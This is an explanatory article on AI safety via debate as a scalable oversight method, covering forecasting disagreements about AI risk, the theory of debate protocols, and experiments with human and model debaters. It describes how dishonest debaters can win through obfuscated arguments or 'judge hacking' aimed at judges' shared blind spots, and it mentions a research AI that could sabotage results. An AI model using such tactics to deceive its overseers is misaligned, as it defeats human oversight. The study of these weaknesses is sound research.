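The fourth explanation is that the groups differ in how they reason about any unprecedented event. One concerned participant, whom the study calls Teshi, observed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those.

Both methods are valid, but they can give very different answers. Suppose extinction requires five failures, each with a 30% chance given the ones before it. The risk is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Now suppose survival requires five successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it. The chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% risk. None of these ten probabilities sounds extreme, but somebody who gave them all would contradict themselves without noticing. The answer depends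 on which list is right, and nobody could settle that with the observations available in 2023.

The groups also disagreed about whether it was more extraordinary to claim that humanity would disappear within decades or that it would keep living safely alongside AI smarter than itself.

This explanation fits the evidence, but the project did not test it. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred it from what participants wrote, and it partly covers whatever the first three explanations did not account for. A reader of the online summary objected that trusting long theoretical arguments is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusts them on other subjects; otherwise it could be special pleading for one conclusion. Another reader suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory because they have no precedents to cite, while people who predict continuity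 can point to history. Running the same exercise on a different long-range dispute would help separate these possibilities. Rosenberg and colleagues say they would like to study whether the difference carries over to other debates, and whether personality differences, such as the sceptics' better record of meeting deadlines, play a part.

The simplest explanation, which the study mentions in passing, may be that the participants started with different beliefs and that reading each other's comments gave them little new evidence about what AI will do.

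### Who has been right so far?

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 questions that were settled by mid-2025, out of 172 in the tournament. Four of them were about progress in AI, and both groups underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

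| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less wrong on all four, giving the actual results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This is a reason to be wary of trusting the superforecasters on AI because of their record elsewhere.

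On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. In these examples, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

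Participants' accuracy on short-term forecasts also had little relation to their views of the long-term risks. When the Institute compared their accuracy scores with their estimates of various risks by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero.

That is a weak test, because most of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and many asked about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or a continuation of current trends. The four AI results are some evidence against the superforecasters' expectation of slow progress, but weaker evidence about extinction. In the 2023 project, both groups already expected very capable AI this century, and the median sceptic would not have changed their estimate of catastrophe on learning that AI could solve new mathematical problems.

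More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### An audience with less to unlearn

People who know less about AI risk seem to change their minds more easily. At the Harvard book talk in March 2026, Kestin and Soares matched 89 listeners' answers from before and after the event. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the five researchers named in the concerned group's favourite crux. He spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

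Listeners' average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The question told them to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Among the 15 listeners who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 points. The average rose by 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs.

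These groups began with similar estimates. By the end, the less familiar listeners were more worried than the more familiar ones, so the event raised the audience's average estimate but also created a disagreement among listeners. The less familiar listeners also had the largest rise in confidence, after about an hour on a question whose answer nobody can check.

One explanation is that arguments work best on people who haven't heard them. The forecasters in the 2023 project knew most of the arguments by the end, and the concerned group had probably known them for years, so repeating them for eight weeks could add little. If so, the judge in a model debate may be much easier to persuade than the forecasters were, because the judge is usually new to the question. Kestin and Soares suggest another possibility, that experts could better appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that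 models trained on human writing may find human values easier to interpret. Newcomers may also have deferred to the speaker.

The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It had no control group, its listeners chose to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and one of the study's two authors was trying to persuade them. Some listeners may have given the answer they thought the event called for, though the survey was anonymous. The result for experts comes from two people. A better test would randomly assign newcomers to hear Soares, an equally able sceptic, or both.

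## Why might debate between models work in theory?

Soares changed some minds in a Harvard audience in about an hour, and an equally able sceptic might have swayed them the other way. If the better speaker wins whichever side they argue for, training models on a judge's verdicts will only make them better speakers. The 2018 proposal therefore depends on the debater with the right answer having an advantage. Irving and colleagues made this their central claim, arguing that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They gave reasons to believe this but did not prove it, and wrote that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

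### One line of argument

The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater wins exactly when the other loses, so neither gains by covering for the other. Irving and colleagues hope that, if the central claim is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing only their own strategy. They also hope that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, will get close to such an equilibrium, as it did for Go. They hope the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained without safety measures, since developers might not use the method otherwise.

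"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can't say anything more that would change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali would still have been a good enough counter to her original answer, Alaska.

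A careful traveller would compare the beaches, the weather and much else, but the debate can stay short because it follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues think one line can be enough if both debaters are strong, because each picks the best available reply at every turn. They compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on an enormous number of possible games, but a novice can watch two strong players finish one game and count the score.

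### What a limited judge can decide

The mathematical support for this idea comes from complexity theory, which sorts questions by the time and memory needed to answer them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps it takes can grow like *n*² or *n*³, where *n* is the length of the question, but not like 2ⁿ. For a question of length 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰.

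Working alone, this judge can answer questions in the class mathematicians call P. With one adviser who supplies a solution, the judge can also confirm a "yes" to questions in NP, such as whether a giant sudoku has a solution. The judge can check a completed grid quickly, even though finding it may take impossibly long.

A second debater extends the judge's reach further. Suppose Alice makes an argument *x*, Bob makes a reply *y*, and the judge applies a fixed test *H* to the question *q* and both statements. Alice can force a win if

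∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

which means that she has some argument that passes the test whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

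Debate can settle whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited. Forcing a win means having a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on until the first player wins. A debate has the same form, so two debaters can settle the question by playing the game. The judge only has to check that they followed the rules and what the final score was.

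This result depends on optimal play, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. They don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The result shows that a weak judge need not be the limiting factor if the debaters are good enough and the judge applies the test correctly.

### A dispute over 1,024 steps

The counting game with prime numbers worked by repeatedly halving the range in dispute, and the same method works for any long calculation with fixed rules. Suppose the rule is to square a number, add 1 and keep the last three digits. Starting from 0, the first results are 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 330. The debaters disagree about the result after 1,024 steps. The right answer is 26, but Alice says 205.

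(From 26 onwards the results repeat every six steps, so a patient reader can check the table below. Suppose the judge hasn't noticed this and has time to check only one step.)

At each turn, Alice has to state the result at the midpoint of the disputed stretch. If Bob agrees with that result, her mistake must come later. If he disagrees, she has made a mistake by that point.

| Halving | Alice's claim | Bob | Steps still in dispute |
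|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 802 after step 512 | agrees | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 677 after step 768 | disagrees | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 26 after step 640 | agrees | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 901 after step 704 | disagrees | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 330 after step 672 | agrees | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 26 after step 688 | agrees | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 205 after step 696 | disagrees | 689 to 696 |
| 8 | 802 after step 692 | agrees | 693 to 696 |
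| 9 | 330 after step 694 | disagrees | 693 to 694 |
| 10 | 205 after step 693 | agrees | 694 |

Alice and Bob now agree that the result after step 693 was 205, and Alice is committed to 330 after step 694. The judge works out that 205² + 1 is 42,026, which leaves 26, and rules against Alice.

If Alice had been honest, she would have said 26 at the start and given the correct number at every midpoint. Wherever Bob objected, he would have ended up disputing a correct step. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one halving, so a dispute over a million steps takes about 20 halvings.

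The debaters do nearly all the computation. Bob, for example, can tell which half contains the mistake only because he can do the calculation himself.

### When nobody can find the flaw

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which two human experts stood in for AI models and argued before a judge. One expert honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The aim was to find either rules under which the honest expert wins, or a question and a dishonest strategy that reliably beat the honest expert. Because the researchers were looking for loopholes and changed the rules along the way, the debates don't give a meaningful win rate.

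A dishonest debater could leave a term undefined and choose its meaning later, depending on the objection. Cross-examination helps to prevent this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which has no access to anything said since. A dishonest debater then has to either fix all the details in advance, which gives the honest debater something definite to attack, or risk contradicting the copy. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cross-examination also expands the class of questions that debate can resolve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

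The other loophole was harder to close. A dishonest debater could build a long argument from many plausible steps, at least one of them wrong, without knowing which. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but couldn't find the wrong step either. Barnes called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Suppose, for example, that *N* is a 617-digit number and the product of two large primes. Standard tests quickly show that *N* isn't prime, but they don't find its divisors. Finding them is so hard that much of modern encryption relies on that difficulty. Alice claims that *N* is prime. She splits the possible divisors, from 2 up to the square root of *N*, into 1,024 ranges and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no divisor of *N*. Of these claims, 1,023 are true, and the one about the range containing the smaller prime is false.

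When Alice splits the range into two halves, Bob knows that the claim about one of them is false, but he has to guess which. After ten halvings, his chance of having reached the false claim is 1 in 1,024, and they would still need about a thousand more halvings to get down to a single number, which the judge could test by division. Alice will almost certainly end up defending a true statement. Cross-examining her won't help, because she doesn't know where the divisor is either.

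In this case Bob could set aside Alice's argument and show the judge the test that *N* fails. The example represents debates without such a shortcut, where he might ask the judge to accept that the argument has a flaw he can't locate. But a dishonest Bob could make the same objection to any long, correct argument, and the judge couldn't tell the two situations apart.

### Writing everything out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one solution, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. The original PSPACE result puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so an honest debater may have to solve an impossibly hard problem to win. The 2023 protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation.

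It does this by no longer splitting claims repeatedly into subclaims. One debater writes out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, and the other points to a wrong step. Because every step is visible and easy to check, an honest opponent can go through them all with about as much effort as it took to write them. Alice can't use her argument about *N* under these rules, because she would have to write out a separate division for every candidate, and there are more candidates than atoms in the universe.

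The drawback is that many good arguments are also too long to write out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a piece of software. In recursive debate, a critic can go straight to one doubtful function, then to one line, then to the version of a library that the line depends on. In doubly-efficient debate, the model would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

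### Prover and estimator

Their 2025 protocol still splits up the claim but changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick one of Bob's probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins.

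Bob no longer has to know where the divisor of *N* is. He can give each of the 1,024 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. This estimate is badly wrong for one range and almost exactly right for the rest, but Alice can't tell which range is the exception. Her argument fails because she can't point to the estimate that is badly wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, on average, without doing much more computation than she does. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. Irving explained in forum comments that the two debaters need to be the same model, or similar ones. If Alice were much stronger, she could make arguments that she could follow and Bob could not.

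This protocol also has a drawback. If *N* really were prime, Bob could give the same 99.9% for every range, and an honest Alice could object only that each figure was a tenth of a percentage point too low. Her argument would fail even though it was correct. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly affect the main claim.

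Some invented numbers show the difference between stable and unstable arguments. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being right, and each has a 99.9% chance, the conclusion has a 90% chance. If each step's chance is one percentage point lower, the conclusion's chance falls to 33%. But if a conclusion needs only three out of five independent tests to support it, and each test has a 90% chance of doing so, the conclusion has a 99% chance. If each test's chance is five points lower, the conclusion's chance is still 97%. Alice can win with a stable argument even if Bob slightly underestimates every probability.

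The protocol rejects unstable arguments, whether they are true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because a liar can't win on average either way. They also think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends on very precise combinations of imprecise judgements. That seems sensible, though it rules out a lot of mathematics, where a 100-step proof needs every step to be correct. The prover also has to know how to answer the subclaims correctly, which Irving lists as a separate requirement.

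The theory is still changing. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities (how likely one subclaim is, given the others). Three researchers found and corrected the error, then joined as authors. Another weak point is that the supporting evidence may not be independent. If all five tests in the example share the same fault, together they give no more support than one test does, which is 90%. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by someone who does not work on debate, argues that a prover could pass off correlated evidence as independent and the judge could not detect it. Nobody in the field seems to have checked this argument, but the post reports that the 2025 paper itself listed verifying independence as an open problem.

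### How much does the judge have to read?

A protocol that needs thousands of human judgements per question would take too much of people's time to be of much use in training. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the "debate query complexity" of a question as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no facts, that a judge has to read from the question and the transcript to be sure of the right verdict.

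A judge can settle a dispute about a long calculation by reading surprisingly few bits. A calculation can be represented as a circuit of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate that she got wrong. The judge reads the number of that gate, its two inputs and the output Alice claimed for it. For a circuit with *s* gates, that takes at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates.

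The same method can shorten the judge's work in any efficient debate. One debater simulates the judge, and the other points to a mistake in the simulation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that, for any question such debates can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the question's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, no protocol can do much better.

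This reduces the judge's work, but it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the debaters in this model have unlimited computing power and Bob always finds the faulty gate. It also makes the judge's errors more serious. If the whole verdict depends on 23 bits and the judge misreads one, nothing else in the debate will correct the mistake.

### The safety case and its premises

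Nobody would rely on these theorems alone to show that a real system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else would have to be true. Their sketch, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company trains the system through debate to be honest. The argument that it is safe rests on four claims:

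1. The system has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The setting where it works can tolerate some errors.

The third claim depends on continuing to train the system while it is in use. The fourth claim makes research a reasonable place to start, because one wrong result usually does limited harm.

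A winning strategy can exist without a model ever learning it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier theory assumed that debaters already know the judge's standards. In the paper's model, debaters have to work out these standards from the verdicts, one question at a time. The paper identifies cases in which opposing debaters can't learn the right answers at all, while debaters who cooperate to make the best use of the judge learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

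Lechner and colleagues also studied what happens when the judge is sometimes wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, 50 wrong labels lead to roughly 50 extra mistakes, plus a smaller term. For debate, they constructed cases in which a learner with a perfect judge makes only *d* mistakes, but *k* wrong verdicts raise the total to at least some constant times *d* × *k*. If *d* is 20, then 50 wrong verdicts could lead to something like 1,000 mistakes. These are worst cases built for a proof, so they don't show how much damage wrong verdicts would usually do, but they do show that a model can have a high error rate even if its judges are rarely wrong.

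The second claim needs good human input. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes debate as a tree of arguments with human judgements at the tips of the branches. Debate is a way to avoid judging every branch. Irving therefore separates the question of whether the answer would be safe if people did judge every branch from the question of whether training through debate produces that answer. The theorems in this field are mostly about the second question. If people are biased, the answer may be unsafe even if they judge every branch, and then even a perfect debate will reproduce their mistakes.

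### Blind spots

A judge's systematic mistakes are a bigger problem than random ones, because a dishonest debater can exploit them. Suppose the judge in the 1,024-step dispute gets 1% of checks wrong at random. A lying Alice will win about 1% of the time, and adding a few more judges will make this even rarer. Now suppose instead that the judge does every sum correctly except 205² + 1, which always comes out as 330. This judge may look just as reliable in a test, but Alice can put her false step at step 694 and win every time.

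In the talk abstract *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that in any debate, if judges err systematically, debaters can steer the argument towards the judges' blind spots. Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this "judge hacking" in a 2026 paper. Carro and colleagues, who cite that paper, conclude that knowing how judges do on average is not enough, because a debater will look for the claims judges assess worst among those it can reach. There is evidence that people have such blind spots. In an experiment with 369 judges, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026).

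Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But on a question that exploits a bias they share, each might be right only 30% of the time, and the majority only 16%. A jury therefore reduces independent errors but compounds shared ones. Since a debater trained to win would look for shared biases, a jury needs members who think differently, and adding more judges with the same biases won't help.

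### Where the last step can be judged

All of these protocols reduce a hard question to an easier one that a person can answer. UK AISI, the institute behind the safety case, describes scalable oversight in general this way. How well the theory applies therefore depends on the question left for the person to answer at the end of the debate.

When a question can be settled by checkable reasoning, debate can narrow the dispute to a calculation such as 205² + 1, and the judge can be nearly certain of the result. The weak point is the narrowing, because an honest debater may be unable to find the bad step in a long argument. Prover-estimator debate avoids this problem only by rejecting arguments in which every step has to hold.

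A debate over a hidden-evidence question ends with the judge looking at a piece of the evidence. Irving and colleagues allow debaters to reveal small parts of something too large to show in full, such as an image of the sky. The theory then also requires that the debaters can't fake what they reveal and that the judge can understand it out of context. One pixel of a cat photograph meets both conditions. A sentence from a long report may be genuine and still mislead, though the opponent can respond by showing the next sentence.

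Nearly every premise is hard to satisfy when a question has little evidence bearing on it. The dispute in the 2023 project on AI risk depended on judgements such as whether the fate of less intelligent species is a good guide to our own, and splitting that into smaller parts doesn't produce anything a judge can look up or calculate. The halving game works only for processes without randomness, and here nobody knows the rules for even a single step, so it doesn't help either. The prover doesn't know the answers to the subclaims. The arguments are also unstable. If survival requires five things to go right, raising the chance of each from 80% to 90% raises the chance of survival from 33% to 59%, and forecasters can easily differ by that much. A prover-estimator debate would probably reject such an argument from either side, which is safe but doesn't tell the judge what to believe.

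It would also be hard to find out how often the judges were wrong. Irving's approach to human error uses ε for the share of questions that people judge wrongly. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, asked how anyone would determine ε. An experimenter can measure ε for arithmetic, but not for questions without an answer key.

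## Does model debate help when the debaters hold evidence the judge cannot see?

Reading tests have answer keys, so researchers can easily measure how often a judge is wrong. Most early experiments on debate used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories. When QuALITY was built, two groups of readers tried each question, one with 45 seconds to look at the text and one with no time limit. Debate researchers have mostly chosen questions that the timed readers tended to get wrong and the untimed readers got right.

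In the usual set-up, two debaters read the whole story. The judge sees only the question, two answers (one right and one wrong but tempting), and whatever the debaters say or quote. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some people. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer has bounty hunters in place of the masters. The debater with the wrong answer can quote the ship saying that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and add that bounty hunters would also want them undamaged. The other debater can reply that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but cannot prove this by quoting from it.

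Like the cat photograph in Irving and colleagues' game, the story is visible to the debaters but not to the judge. In most of these experiments, software checks each quotation against the text, so the judge knows that the quoted words are genuine, just as the judge in the game knows that the revealed pixel is genuine.

### Two early failures

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument came with up to three short passages from the story. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could look through the story in that time, so the evidence was hard to find but not completely hidden.

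Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the passages that the writers had picked for each side, and some saw both the passages and the arguments. Accuracy was 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, 72.3% to 74.0% with the passages, and 67.7% to 71.7% with the passages and arguments, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Showing judges the passages helped, but adding the arguments did not. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they had decided to ignore the arguments, at least after a while, because they found them misleading.

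These arguments did not respond to each other, which might explain the failure. So Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments and gave 16 of their better judges up to five minutes per judgement. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when they saw only the passages, 72.8% when they also saw arguments, and 72.2% when they saw both arguments and counter-arguments. They declined to answer about 7% or 8% of the time in each case. None of the differences was statistically significant, and a larger penalty for wrong answers did not make the arguments useful either.

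Both experiments set a high bar for debate. They compared it with judging by people who saw no arguments but did see quotations selected by an advocate for each side, which are much of what a debate offers. Adding the arguments to those quotations had no detectable benefit.

### Skilled debaters and GPT-4

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely from the judge and used better debaters. Of their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, 12 were members of New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could comment or ask questions after each round and decided when to end the debate.

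Judges stated a probability for each answer. Their score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* was the final probability they assigned to the right answer and *t* was the number of extra rounds they requested. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who requests three extra rounds and ends up 90% sure scores about −0.3 if right and −3.5 if wrong. This scoring rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and for ending the debate before they have seen most of the story.

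The researchers ran the same test with consultancy, and repeated both with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants:

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

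No judge worked unaided, but in 91% of debates the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%, so an unaided judge would probably have been right about half the time. Judges were right much more often than that in all four formats. Only in human debate did their average score beat what they would have got by always answering 50%.

With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by ten points, even though debate judges saw less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). With GPT-4, there was no significant difference between debate and consultancy. One reason is that GPT-4 used the evidence poorly. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for human debaters.

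GPT-4 also argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, which made consultancy look more effective. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer and 87% of the time when GPT-4 did. They were right less often, 74% of the time, when GPT-4 argued for the right answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches a clumsy lie can be sure the consultant's answer is wrong, whereas a judge who finds no lie may still doubt an honest consultant.

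The human result is encouraging but not very firm. The difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and the sessions weren't fully independent, because several could concern the same story or question. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers did not think of the consultancy comparison until June, so the two differed in who took part and how much practice they had. Six of the 19 participants were also on the research team.

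### Stronger models

A few months later, models did show the gain. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive without further training. For each turn, it wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds. Consultants could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so that judges in both formats read about the same number of words.

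In the main human test, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. Without help, people were right 60% of the time, but on a separate batch of 24 questions, because nobody could judge the same story twice. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% without help. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging without help and judging with the story.

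Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters to test whether training them to persuade only makes them better speakers. Most versions argued more persuasively when they had the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When two copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate if the model was more persuasive. With consultants, however, judges were wrong more often as the consultants became more persuasive.

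Some of the advantage of arguing for the right answer may come from developers training chatbots to be honest. Khan and colleagues found that debaters arguing for the wrong answer often conceded. The researchers reduced the problem by choosing tempting wrong answers and adjusting the debaters' instructions, but they acknowledge that their results may not carry over to a model that is willing and able to deceive.

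### Training debaters to win

Picking the best of 16 arguments is a substitute for training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, which debated copies of itself. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each one. The judge's confidence at the end showed which speech had worked better, and training made the model more likely to write speeches like that one. This stage of training didn't use the correct answers.

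The researchers trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from the two previous studies, partly because the ordinary version sided with the consultant too often. It did so 72% of the time, though the consultant was right only half the time.

During training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. On 433 questions not used in training, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants given similar training also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

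After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while the consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech was already in its first. The debaters' new skills also worked on GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained with, whose verdicts ranked the different versions almost exactly as the original judge's did. The consultants' skills transferred much less well, so they had probably learned some tricks that worked only on the original judge.

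Four points is a modest gain for a method meant mainly for training. But it is evidence that rewarding a model for winning can make its arguments more useful to the judge, at least when the judge can see genuine quotations.

### Quotations and replies

Quotations seem to help the judge more than arguments do in these debates. Khan and colleagues tested model judges on debates with only arguments, only quotations, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a debater with the wrong answer could make things up, and highest with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one, which fits what Parrish and colleagues had found with people two years earlier. Khan and colleagues kept them anyway, because arguments make a debate easier for people to follow and are closer to how people use these models.

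The human judges seem to have noticed the same thing. In a survey partway through the project, 81% of the 16 judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations.

Judges' mistakes often happened because they never saw the decisive passage. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts in Khan and colleagues' human test, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern with human debaters and consultants, at 46% for debate and 52% for consultancy. A judge can't easily tell whether a consultant is hiding a passage, and doesn't know what to ask for. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and has a strong incentive to quote that passage, whereas members of a group with a hidden profile tend not to share their private facts.

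Debaters' replies to each other helped much less. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds didn't make model judges more accurate, and that weaker judges became less accurate after the second round. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference either. Arnesen and colleagues found that one-turn debates, in which neither side can respond to the other, worked as well as two-turn debates.

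That result fits poorly with the original theory, which relies on debaters exposing each other's errors. It may only mean that these models were bad at exposing errors, or that the questions were too simple to require it. A single good quotation can settle a question about a short story, whereas the dispute over 1,024 steps takes ten exchanges to narrow down.

### The trouble with consultancy as a baseline

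Most of these results compare debate with consultancy, a weak baseline because the only adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate could beat it just because the judge always hears someone defend the right answer, even if the debaters never engage with each other.

Arnesen and colleagues measured how much of the gap this explains by adding two intermediate formats:

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
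|---|---|
| One consultant, with the right answer half the time | 68% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer, in separate sessions, with the judge's two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants' arguments side by side ("double consultancy") | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points come from the judge hearing both sides, before either side has seen the other's argument. The other two may not come entirely from replies, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. If debate's advantage over consultancy in the earlier studies broke down similarly, most of it would have remained without any replies. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested double consultancy, so there is no way to tell.

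Researchers now use double consultancy, the harder comparison, more often. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people use advice from AI, notes that it was the strongest of Arnesen and colleagues' baselines. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares its protocols with both double consultancy and an unaided judge.

When the evidence is hidden, an unaided judge is a weak baseline, because a judge who has not read the story can do little more than guess and almost any genuine information will help. A judge who has read the story is a much stronger baseline, and debate did not outperform it in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

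### Scoring the incentive to be honest

Judge accuracy is also a flawed measure because it can be high even when a protocol provides no oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a deliberately silly protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge using OpenTrust would be right just as often. But the judge would still believe the model if it started lying.

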